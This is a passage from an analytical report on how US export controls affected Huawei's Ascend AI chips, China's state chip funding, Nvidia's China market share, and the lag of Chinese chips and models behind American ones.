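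In July 2026 Huawei exhibited a working version with 1,024 chips, an eighth of the maximum (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布*). Huawei has also reduced the number of chips planned for the next-generation system, the Atlas 960, from 15,488 in its earlier roadmap to 4,096 in the version it announced in September.

Huawei argued in its September keynote that large linked systems greatly speed up training (杨 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). It said that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a conventional cluster of 100,000 chips. In Huawei's simulation, a cluster of the same size built from 4,096-chip systems used its chips 2.75 times as efficiently as one built from eight-chip servers. Eliminating communication that took 40% of the time would speed up training by at most two-thirds. Faster communication alone could produce a 2.75-fold gain only if communication took up at least 64%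 of the time in the conventional cluster. Huawei therefore either compared its system with a very poor alternative or included other improvements.

McGuire does not dispute that Huawei can link its chips well. When he analysed the question in government, he and his colleagues assumed that linking them involved no loss. He objects that a company with few chips can build only a few large systems. Even in his high scenario, Huawei could make only about 600 of the 8,192-chip systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks. Linking can give one Chinese company a machine powerful enough for a demanding job, but it cannot increase China's total computing power.

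### Software

Poor software can leave much of a chip's computing power unused. Epoch AI cites a test in which a rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another on the same hardware. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

Developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, which the leading AI companies have used and helped to improve for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

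CANN should improve as more companies use it, because they find faults that Huawei can fix. Huawei has published much of the code so that outsiders can change it, and it said in September that 61% of CANN's developers work outside the company. About 5,270 people a month contribute to or use the project. Standard tools such as PyTorch, which most AI researchers use, now work with Ascend.

Export controls help Huawei by giving Chinese developers a reason to put up with its immature software. Better software can bring an Ascend chip closer to its rated performance, but not beyond it. Some improvements, such as models that need less memory, would also benefit Nvidia's customers.

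### Running models on Ascend

Companies need large linked systems more for training a model than for running one. They can run many separate copies, each on a modest number of chips, and a fault in one copy does not stop the others. The South China Morning Post reported in June that Chinese companies already used domestic chips widely to run models (Shen, 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*).

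DeepSeek is the most prominent example. On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The state-run Global Times gives figures from DeepSeek's live service in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, the typical user waited 0.28 seconds for an answer to begin. One Ascend card earned about $17.60 an hour at DeepSeek's off-peak prices.

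In October DeepSeek had reported revenue of $38 an hour per chip, also at off-peak prices, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026). If those were Nvidia chips, an Ascend earned a little under half as much. But the type of chip is unclear, and the two figures may be for different models.

The Chinese company MiniMax makes the more ambitious claim that its M4 model produces 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, as many as rival models produce on Nvidia's GB300 systems, which use B300s (Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). This compares different models as well as different chips. MiniMax designed M4 to use only about 0.2% of the stored text at each step and to keep some data on ordinary solid-state drives, which saves scarce HBM. M4 would presumably run faster on a GB300 too. The result is good evidence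 that a company can design a model around the Ascend's weaknesses, but not that the two chips are equally fast.

Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet this demand. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Those 160,000 chips would provide only about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

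The newspaper also reports that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60%, telling customers components were scarce. If Epoch AI's $20,000 was the price before the increase, the chip now costs about $32,000. A B300 would then offer 60% more memory speed per dollar, the only measure on which Huawei had matched Nvidia.

### Training models on Ascend

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text. This usually takes more computing power than post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions. During pre-training, thousands of chips work on the same model and have to combine their results after every step, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

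In June 2026 Shen wrote that no leading Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. According to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei did post-train DeepSeek's largest model that month, using a cluster of 1,000 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, described the post-training as a leap but added that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

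The best-documented case of pre-training came in November. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a laboratory at state-owned China Telecom describes training a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 910Cs. The 910C is good at multiplying matrices, the bulk of the work in a large model, but weaker at other arithmetic and at fetching data from memory. The engineers gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones so that the chips would spend more of their time multiplying matrices. This raised training speed by about 10%.

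The project shows that Chinese engineers can now complete a large training run on Huawei's chips, which DeepSeek and Huawei had failed to do with R2. The run was still small by current standards, since its 8,192 chips were together rated at about 6,500 H100-equivalents, while xAI's largest data centre already had about 275,000 in late 2025. The China Telecom report mainly contains measurements of speed, so it is not evidence that the model is as capable as the leading ones.

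The delivery company Meituan has also reported training its LongCat-2.0 model on 50,000 domestic chips, and ByteDance has reported pre-training its open-source Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. Chi and Xu do not name the manufacturers, so the chips may not have been Ascend chips. Huawei says that developers have trained more than 40 models from scratch on its chips. In September, however, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories were still training mostly on Nvidia chips. By early December 2026 there was good evidence that developers could train large models on Ascend, but no evidence that they had trained one of the world's best models on it.

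### The 960 and stacked logic

Huawei now plans to release the 960DT, the training version of its next Ascend chip, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The 960PR should follow in the third quarter, one quarter early. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that when Huawei announced these dates, it also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

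Huawei says that a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips will perform 8 million trillion 8-bit operations per second. Each chip would therefore be rated about as fast as an H100 and twice as fast as a 950. McGuire and Epoch AI both forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, but on the older schedule Huawei would not release the 960 until the end of that year. If the 960DT arrives in early 2027 as promised, Nvidia's Rubin chip will be about nine times as powerful as Huawei's best.

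A better chip may not increase Huawei's total output of computing power. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same process as the 950, so Huawei will probably need more silicon in each chip to double its computing power. Huawei also plans to give each 960 about 250 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 96 or 144 in the 950DT. If the supply of HBM is fixed, making 960s instead of 144-gigabyte 950DTs would raise total computing power by only about 12%, and making them instead of the 96-gigabyte version would reduce it.

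The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, and Huawei says each will again double computing power. Epoch AI expects the 970 to come close to Nvidia's B200, which appeared in late 2024. Most of the improvement would have to come from putting more or larger dies in each package, because SMIC's next process would raise transistor density by only about 20%.

Huawei hopes to use LogicFolding, its technique for stacking logic, in Ascends from 2030. Stacking raises density and shortens some of the wires between transistors. Putting memory directly on top of the logic could also speed up the supply of data, because the connections could cover the whole face of the die instead of only its edges. But each stacked chip uses at least twice as much silicon, so the technique does not help with a shortage of wafers. Stacking also makes cooling harder, and Huawei is practising on phone chips that use about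 10 watts, whereas an Ascend uses hundreds. Nvidia plans to stack much denser layers of logic in 2028, two years before Huawei's target for Ascends.

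## State funding, protected demand and whether the controls caused them

Huawei's planned chips depend on factories and toolmakers that the Chinese state was financing years before the United States restricted them. Chinese officials have also steered customers towards domestic chips, and since 2025 they have resisted Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let China buy. The controls cannot have caused funding that came before them, but they may have increased it or made Chinese buyers accept domestic products they had avoided.

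### How public money reaches chipmakers

The main national channel is the Big Fund, a semiconductor investment fund that the government has raised in three phases.

| Phase | Size | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 139 billion yuan | Chip factories, with smaller sums for design, packaging and equipment |
| 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Factories again, with more for equipment and materials |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Large factories, equipment and materials |

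CSIS's *Collateral Damage* puts the third phase at $47.5 billion. Six state-owned banks supplied about a third of its capital.

The fund buys shares in chipmakers or in the subsidiaries that own their factories. In May 2020, for example, the fund's second phase and a Shanghai government fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in SMIC's plant for advanced chips in the city. Such shareholders can wait years for a profit, which helps a factory that has to buy its machines long before it sells a chip. State banks also lend to chipmakers, presumably more readily when the government is a part-owner.

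Local governments want chip factories for the jobs and prestige. In January 2026 Zhejiang province set five-year targets for designing and making chips at 7 to 3 nanometres, following similar efforts in Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to CSIS.

China's finance ministry increased tax relief for chip research by 20% in September 2023, according to The Diplomat's *China Boosts Semiconductor Subsidies as US Tightens Restrictions* (2023). Such relief is most useful to companies that are already profitable.

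Total state funding is uncertain. CSIS estimates that China has put about $150 billion of public money into the effort that began in 2014, nearly three times what the United States authorized in its 2022 CHIPS Act. But in 2020 Khan and Flynn gave the same figure for what China planned to spend over ten years, and The Diplomat gave it as the minimum value of Chinese chip subsidies in 2022. Because the figure has hardly changed since 2020, it doesn't help in judging whether spending rose after the controls.

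Some of the money went to projects that failed. HSMC, a Wuhan start-up backed by local government, planned a 128-billion-yuan factory to make 14-nanometre chips, but it ran out of money in 2020 and never began production. Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that had bought or founded companies across the chip industry, defaulted on its bonds the same year. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained the Big Fund's general manager, and in 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. Yet Unigroup had launched YMTC, now China's leading maker of flash memory.

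The industry grew quickly but missed its main target. The government wanted domestic chips to meet 70% of Chinese demand by the end of 2025, but CSIS puts the actual share at about 30%.

### How Nvidia lost much of the Chinese market

Subsidies helped companies make chips, but Chinese customers still preferred better foreign ones. Beijing has pressed them for decades to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results. It became stricter in 2024, when the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

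AI companies had more freedom at first. But although Washington began licensing sales of Nvidia's H20 chips again in August 2025, Nvidia said late that month that it had shipped none under the new licences, according to Fortune (2025).

Beijing then intervened openly, banning certain Nvidia chips in September 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025). TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up* cites a Financial Times report that the government had barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia processors. At about the same time, the state-owned operator China Unicom was installing domestic AI chips in a data centre in Qinghai province.

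Beijing also resisted the stronger H200 after Trump approved its sale. CSIS reports that it encouraged companies to boycott American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was planning to cap imports of advanced AI chips.

The two governments also set conditions that were hard for buyers to meet together. American rules required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Chinese companies had ordered H200s, but Nvidia had not shipped any by the spring of 2026.

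Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell sharply over these years. The earliest figure below comes from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in an interview with the Associated Press, which quotes it in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The 2024 figure comes from the research firm Bernstein. The latest comes from the market researcher IDC, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

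| Period | Nvidia's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | About 95% | Huang |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | IDC |

Huang opposes the controls, so he has a reason to give a high starting figure, and the three sources may define the market differently. But the fall is too large for these problems to explain all of it.

IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, making up for about half of that drop. Huawei had 28% of the market, Alibaba's chip company T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Their combined 47% was close to the 50% that TrendForce had projected for all Chinese suppliers in 2026.

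Huang gave a very different figure in the spring, saying that Nvidia's share in China had "dropped to zero". IDC may have counted weaker chips that need no licence, or chips that reached China through resellers, while Huang may have meant only Nvidia's own current sales to data centres.

At Huawei's annual conference in the autumn of 2026, Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). But by IDC's count, Nvidia shipped 19% more chips than Huawei in the first half of the year. Huawei had planned to ship most of its 950PR chips in the second half, so it may have overtaken Nvidia in the third quarter. Xu may also have been comparing revenue, or counting only some of Nvidia's products.

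Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, because of orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But Nvidia said that American restrictions lowered its revenue forecast for one quarter of 2025 by $8 billion. That is more than Huawei earned from AI chips in all of 2025, so most of the money that Chinese companies would have spent on Nvidia chips did not go to Huawei.

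### What changed after the controls began

China's policy of replacing foreign chip technology is older than the American controls. In September 2015 the government published a roadmap for Made in China 2025, its plan to upgrade Chinese manufacturing. The roadmap set market-share targets and deadlines for domestic manufacturers, including makers of chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that the roadmap came well before April 2018, when the United States restricted chip sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and began the present series of controls.

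State spending was already rising before the controls of 2022 and 2023, and it rose further after them. The second phase of the Big Fund was 47% larger than the first. At the same growth rate, the third phase would have been about 300 billion yuan, but it was 344 billion. The controls might therefore account for about 44 billion yuan, or 13% of the third phase. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only two phases. The second phase also came after the ZTE ban and Huawei's addition to the Entity List, and might have been smaller without them.

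In December 2022, two months after the first broad American rule, Reuters reported that China was working on a support package of more than 1 trillion yuan (quoted in ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations*). The third Big Fund was about a third of that size.

Beijing also changed who controls the money. In 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the commission's leader, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also heads the semiconductor group that approves mergers and directs research funding to private companies working on "bottleneck technologies". The timing is consistent with a response to the controls, but the corruption cases of 2022 were another good reason to reorganize.

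Chinese chipmakers' purchasing changed more clearly than state spending did. Before the controls tightened, Chinese machines had 10% to 15% of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment, and their share had barely grown despite state support since 2014. CSIS reports that their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. In etching and thin-film deposition, the share reached 40%.

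CSIS thinks these gains probably came mostly from machines for making older chips. The toolmaker Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. Chinese factories could still import most machines of this kind, so they were preparing for future US restrictions or following government instructions to buy Chinese, not simply replacing equipment that the United States had already refused to sell them.

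CSIS also links the controls to a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022. The broad rule took effect only in October, too late to have caused most of that year's fall.

New customers mattered more than new companies. At least nine Chinese AI chip designers have now each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 chips, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E. But Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon had all developed chips before October 2022. The controls gave these companies a much better chance of selling the chips they were already designing.

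### What studies of Chinese firms found

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of American controls by comparing affected Chinese firms with similar unaffected firms. If the two groups were changing at the same rate before a rule and diverged afterwards, the divergence is an estimate of the rule's effect.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a 2007 rule on exports that could help China's military. BIS proposed restricting 77 product categories but dropped 18 from the final rule. The researchers could therefore compare firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

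Affected firms' imports of the restricted products from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The firms increased their spending on research and development by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers responded even more strongly, filing more than four times as many patents related to the restricted products. Among the affected firms, the response came mainly from those the state did not own, which suggests they were not just following government orders.

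This comparison is unusually good, but BIS considered products' military use and whether China could buy them elsewhere when it chose which to drop, so the two groups of importers may have differed in ways that affected their research. Patents are also better evidence of effort than of success, since a company can patent many improvements to a machine and still make a poor one.

Studies of the Entity List disagree about its effect on innovation. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found in *Technological Decoupling?* that listed Chinese firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than similar unlisted firms, or 14% fewer after adjusting for patent quality. The decline occurred entirely among firms that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that the firms were hurt by losing access to people as well as goods. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025)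 found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields, relative to unrestricted ones.

Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found the opposite effect on patents. They studied companies traded on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and concluded that being put on the Entity List increased both research spending and patent applications. Their sample leaves out Huawei, which is not publicly traded, and covers different years from Cao and colleagues' study, so both results may be right for the firms each studied.

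Another study of publicly traded manufacturers, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that the firms' research spending relative to their size rose by 16.58% in the following year, partly because government subsidies increased. This is direct evidence that American controls can cause some Chinese state funding. But the extra research had little effect on the firms' output of innovations, or even reduced it.

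Listing also seems to shrink companies without bankrupting them. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that it reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, but finds no clear effect on solvency. The estimated loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although only firms listed early had five years of data.

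These averages probably miss some important cases. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organizations on the list had enough financial data to include. Each needed at least three years of data after its listing, so firms that collapsed quickly would be missing. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether a listed company had moved business to a new affiliate, which would reduce its revenue without any real loss to its owners.

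The studies agree better about suppliers than about the firms that lost access to American goods. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in Chinese patents in fields that supply technology to sanctioned fields, which fits the much larger effect Liu and colleagues found. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, found that American companies stopped selling to targeted Chinese customers, who then formed new relationships with suppliers in China and elsewhere. A refusal to sell can therefore hurt the buyer while helping the Chinese company that replaces the American seller.

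None of these studies can measure the effects of the October 2022 AI chip rules. Liu and colleagues' estimates end in 2013, and Cao and colleagues examined firms listed by 2019. Even Albertson and colleagues, whose data run to 2024, could include only companies listed early enough to have three years of accounts afterwards. The 2022 rules are also harder to study because they affected China's whole advanced chip industry at once, leaving no similar group of Chinese firms for comparison.

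### Whether Beijing would have displaced Nvidia anyway

CSIS argues that the controls gave customers a reason to use domestic chips and machines, which decades of Chinese industrial policy had failed to do. The Cipher Brief also argues that the controls promoted self-reliance, though it accepts that they bought time. Nvidia's market share before the controls supports this argument. Beijing had been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2014, but Nvidia still supplied nearly all of China's AI chips.

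Beijing may have been waiting for a usable substitute. It resisted H20s and H200s when Washington was ready to sell them, so by then American denial was no longer keeping those chips out. China had protected other industries without American controls, as Feith pointed out, and might have protected Huawei too once its chips were good enough.

But Beijing's resistance came after nearly three years of controls, and Washington's reversals on the A800 and H20 had given Chinese officials good reason to doubt that H200 supplies would last. The controls could therefore have caused Beijing's resistance even though Washington had relaxed them.

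Older types of chip give some idea of what China would have done without controls. American rules mostly left China free to make these chips, and its capacity still grew four times as fast as world demand from 2014 to 2025, according to CSIS. Most of that growth would probably have happened without any controls, although fear of future ones may have encouraged some of it.

In China's AI chip market, by contrast, Nvidia still had a 66% share in 2024, two years into the controls, because it could legally sell the H20. Its share then fell by about half as first Washington and then Beijing blocked its chips. Tom's Hardware reports that many Chinese companies still want Nvidia hardware, especially for training, and that smuggling remains rampant. If both governments had allowed free trade, Nvidia would probably still be the market leader.

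Beijing would probably have tried to displace Nvidia eventually, but the controls seem to have made it act sooner, though there is no good basis for saying by how many years. They also seem to have made Chinese companies more willing to cooperate. It would help to know whether Beijing would refuse a dependable supply of Nvidia's best chips, but Washington has not offered one since 2022.

The loss of TSMC complicates any estimate of the controls' effect. If the United States had never cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories, Huawei could have had much better Ascend chips by now. Beijing might then have been able to push Nvidia out of China earlier, but with chips made in Taiwan. China would have had a stronger AI chip company but less reason to build its own chip factories.

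Inside China, product denial mostly helped Huawei and its smaller rivals, while equipment denial helped Chinese toolmakers. The toolmakers gained most in etching and deposition, where they already had competitive products, and much less in lithography, where denial was strictest.

Controls on chipmaking equipment also limited how much Huawei could gain from the controls on AI chips, so some of the demand that Nvidia lost went unmet or moved to rented computers abroad.

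## How much time denial buys against a fixed target and a moving one

A first nuclear bomb is a fixed target because the amount of uranium it needs does not grow over time. Each year of progress therefore brought Pakistan closer, and denying it imports could only delay the bomb. Computing power for AI is a moving target, so Huawei can make more and better chips every year and still fall further behind if Nvidia improves faster.

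If denial delays a first bomb by two years, its effect on that goal ends once the state has the bomb. But a state that falls two years behind in a race stays two years behind until it speeds up or the leader slows down. How much that gap matters depends on how far the leader advances in two years.

### Where the contrast breaks down

Some uses of AI need only a fixed level of ability, however good the best models are. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI models examined the hacking skills of Kimi K3, the flagship model of the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the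 whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can cheaply try again may need only one success. Nobody was defending the simulated network. If real companies use better AI to find and fix their own flaws, attackers will need more capable models, which makes the target a moving one again.

CSIS similarly argues that, to train the largest models, China needs only enough computing power in one place for one laboratory to keep up, not as much as the United States has. It says China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep pace as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But it expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, so the minimum China needs is rising.

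Nuclear weapons can also become a moving target, once a state wants an arsenal that could survive an attack by a rival that keeps building more weapons. But the delays estimated for India and Pakistan are mostly delays in reaching fixed thresholds, such as a working enrichment plant or an engine that works in flight.

### The lag in chip performance

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, separates two gaps that people often confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now, which requires a forecast. The lags below are backward-looking.

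Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100 of 2022. The A100 of 2020 did about a third as much as the H100, according to the specifications in Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025). Nvidia therefore passed Huawei's present level between 2020 and 2022, a lag of four to six years. In memory speed, the 950DT falls between the H100 and the H200 of 2024, a lag of two to four years.

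The performance gap can change while the lag stays the same. Blablová and Rahman found that Nvidia's advantage in 16-bit arithmetic shrank from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025, though that comparison used the 910C, which relied heavily on TSMC's dies. In 4-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI expects the advantage to reach about 17-fold in 2027 while the lag stays at about four years. A four-year lag means a larger performance gap when Nvidia is improving faster.

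### The lag in yearly output

Suppose Nvidia's output of computing power grows by a factor of g every year. L years ago, its output was smaller by a factor of g multiplied by itself L times. If Nvidia now makes R times as much as Huawei, it was at Huawei's present level when that factor equalled R, so

L = ln(R) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026 give R = 26.

| Nvidia's yearly growth factor | Huawei's lag in years |
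|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 |

Faster growth by Nvidia means a shorter lag, because a company that has grown quickly was small more recently.

Nvidia's growth has varied. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Nvidia grew at the same rates, it produced about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2023, 3.7 million in 2024 and 9 million in 2025. Its output would have passed Huawei's 2026 level of 880,000 a year around the middle of 2023, which would put Huawei about three years behind.

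These figures for Nvidia are only inferred from the industry's growth, but they look reasonable. They add up to about 14 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI has put the world's total AI computing power at 20 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's share at over 60%, which would be at least 12 million.

The lag is longer if Huawei can use only Chinese HBM and cannot substitute slower memory. Nvidia's output is then about 190 times Huawei's, and the formula gives a lag of five to six years for growth factors between 2.5 and 3.

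Huawei can catch up only if its output grows faster than Nvidia's. If Huawei's output grows by a factor of h each year and Nvidia's by a factor of g, catching up takes ln(R) / (ln(h) − ln(g)) years, where R is the current ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's. For example, if Huawei doubled its output every year while Nvidia's growth slowed to 50% a year, Huawei would need about 11 years.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, or roughly a doubling every year. But the 2030 figure falls between Nvidia's estimated output in 2025 and in 2026, so Huawei's lag behind Nvidia would have grown from about three years to more than four.

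### How much computing power China can use

Huawei's output alone doesn't show how much computing power Chinese AI companies have, because they also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up all these sources through roughly the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
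| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About two-thirds of this computing power came from foreign chips, and some of the Chinese designers' chips contained foreign dies. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million.

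The figures for smuggling and renting are uncertain. When American prosecutors exposed one plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Its estimate of renting includes an allowance for unidentified data centres.

If the world total was 20 million, China had access to about 14% of it. Even if American companies could use all the rest, they would have had about six times as much as China. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so by the lag formula China is about a year and a half behind in usable computing power, which is half its lag in output.

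CSIS forecast a smaller gap for the end of 2025, with 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China. But it counted chips regardless of strength, so a weak H20 counted the same as Nvidia's best. ChinaTalk's measure instead undervalues the H20, treating it as only 15% of an H100 although its fast memory makes it very good at running models.

### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are only months behind American ones on most measures. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. CAISI, the American testing institute, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that in July CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found that V4 Pro and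 Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched the hacking skills of American models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 that lag had been six to ten months.

| Estimate | Chinese models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | The best at each time | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| British institute, hacking only | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
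| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Some commentators think the lag has disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of web design. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the top American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in score. But a difference in score doesn't measure the lag in time, and it tends to shrink as both models approach the maximum score.

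How Kimi K3 compares with American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. Moonshot published results for 35 tests, and Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. Two-thirds of the 35 involved images or agent tasks, and none covered hacking or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The Artificial Analysis index also gives most of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, so scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch AI's index is a better guide to general ability.

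These comparisons cover only released models. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back much stronger models they had already trained. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so an estimated lag of four or five months may have been too low even then.

### Why models are months behind and chips are years behind

Imported and rented chips explain part of the difference, since they halve the lag in computing power. A company can also concentrate its chips on one important training run. Total computing power matters more for serving customers and trying many ideas at once, where Chinese companies are at a serious disadvantage. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined.

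Companies with little computing power have a strong reason to use it efficiently. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training computation. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times as large. American companies can also adopt efficient methods once they are public, so the advantage may be temporary.

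Chinese developers also learn from American models, partly through distillation, in which a strong "teacher" model answers questions and a weaker "student" model is trained on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that describe the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve Alibaba's Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it let developers use one expensive query repeatedly.

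An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Distillation can pass on only some of the teacher model's skills, and the student model still needs computing power. Distillation therefore cannot fully explain why the gap narrowed, though it probably explains much of why it narrowed so quickly.

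Following is also easier than leading, even without distillation. When an American company releases a model that reasons at length before answering, other developers learn that the approach works and can skip many failed experiments. Chip designers can learn from Nvidia's products in the same way, but they still need a factory that can make the chips. Distillation can keep a follower close, but it would help less if the follower caught up, because there would be no stronger model to learn from.

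### Why the lag is not the delay

A short lag can conceal a real delay. Without controls, Chinese models might have been level with American ones, or still several months behind.

In chips, a large part of the lag probably comes from denial. Chinese designers were much closer to Nvidia when TSMC could make their chips. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910A of 2019 did about twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's best chip of that year. In 2022 the Chinese start-up Biren announced the BR100, which had a slightly higher rating than the H100, but export restrictions on TSMC's wafers kept it off the market. Ratings overstate what these chips could do in practice, but they suggest that Huawei would now be less than four years behind if it had access to TSMC. For chips made in Chinese factories, the delay from denial is probably much shorter than the lag, because SMIC was already about five years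 behind in 2020.

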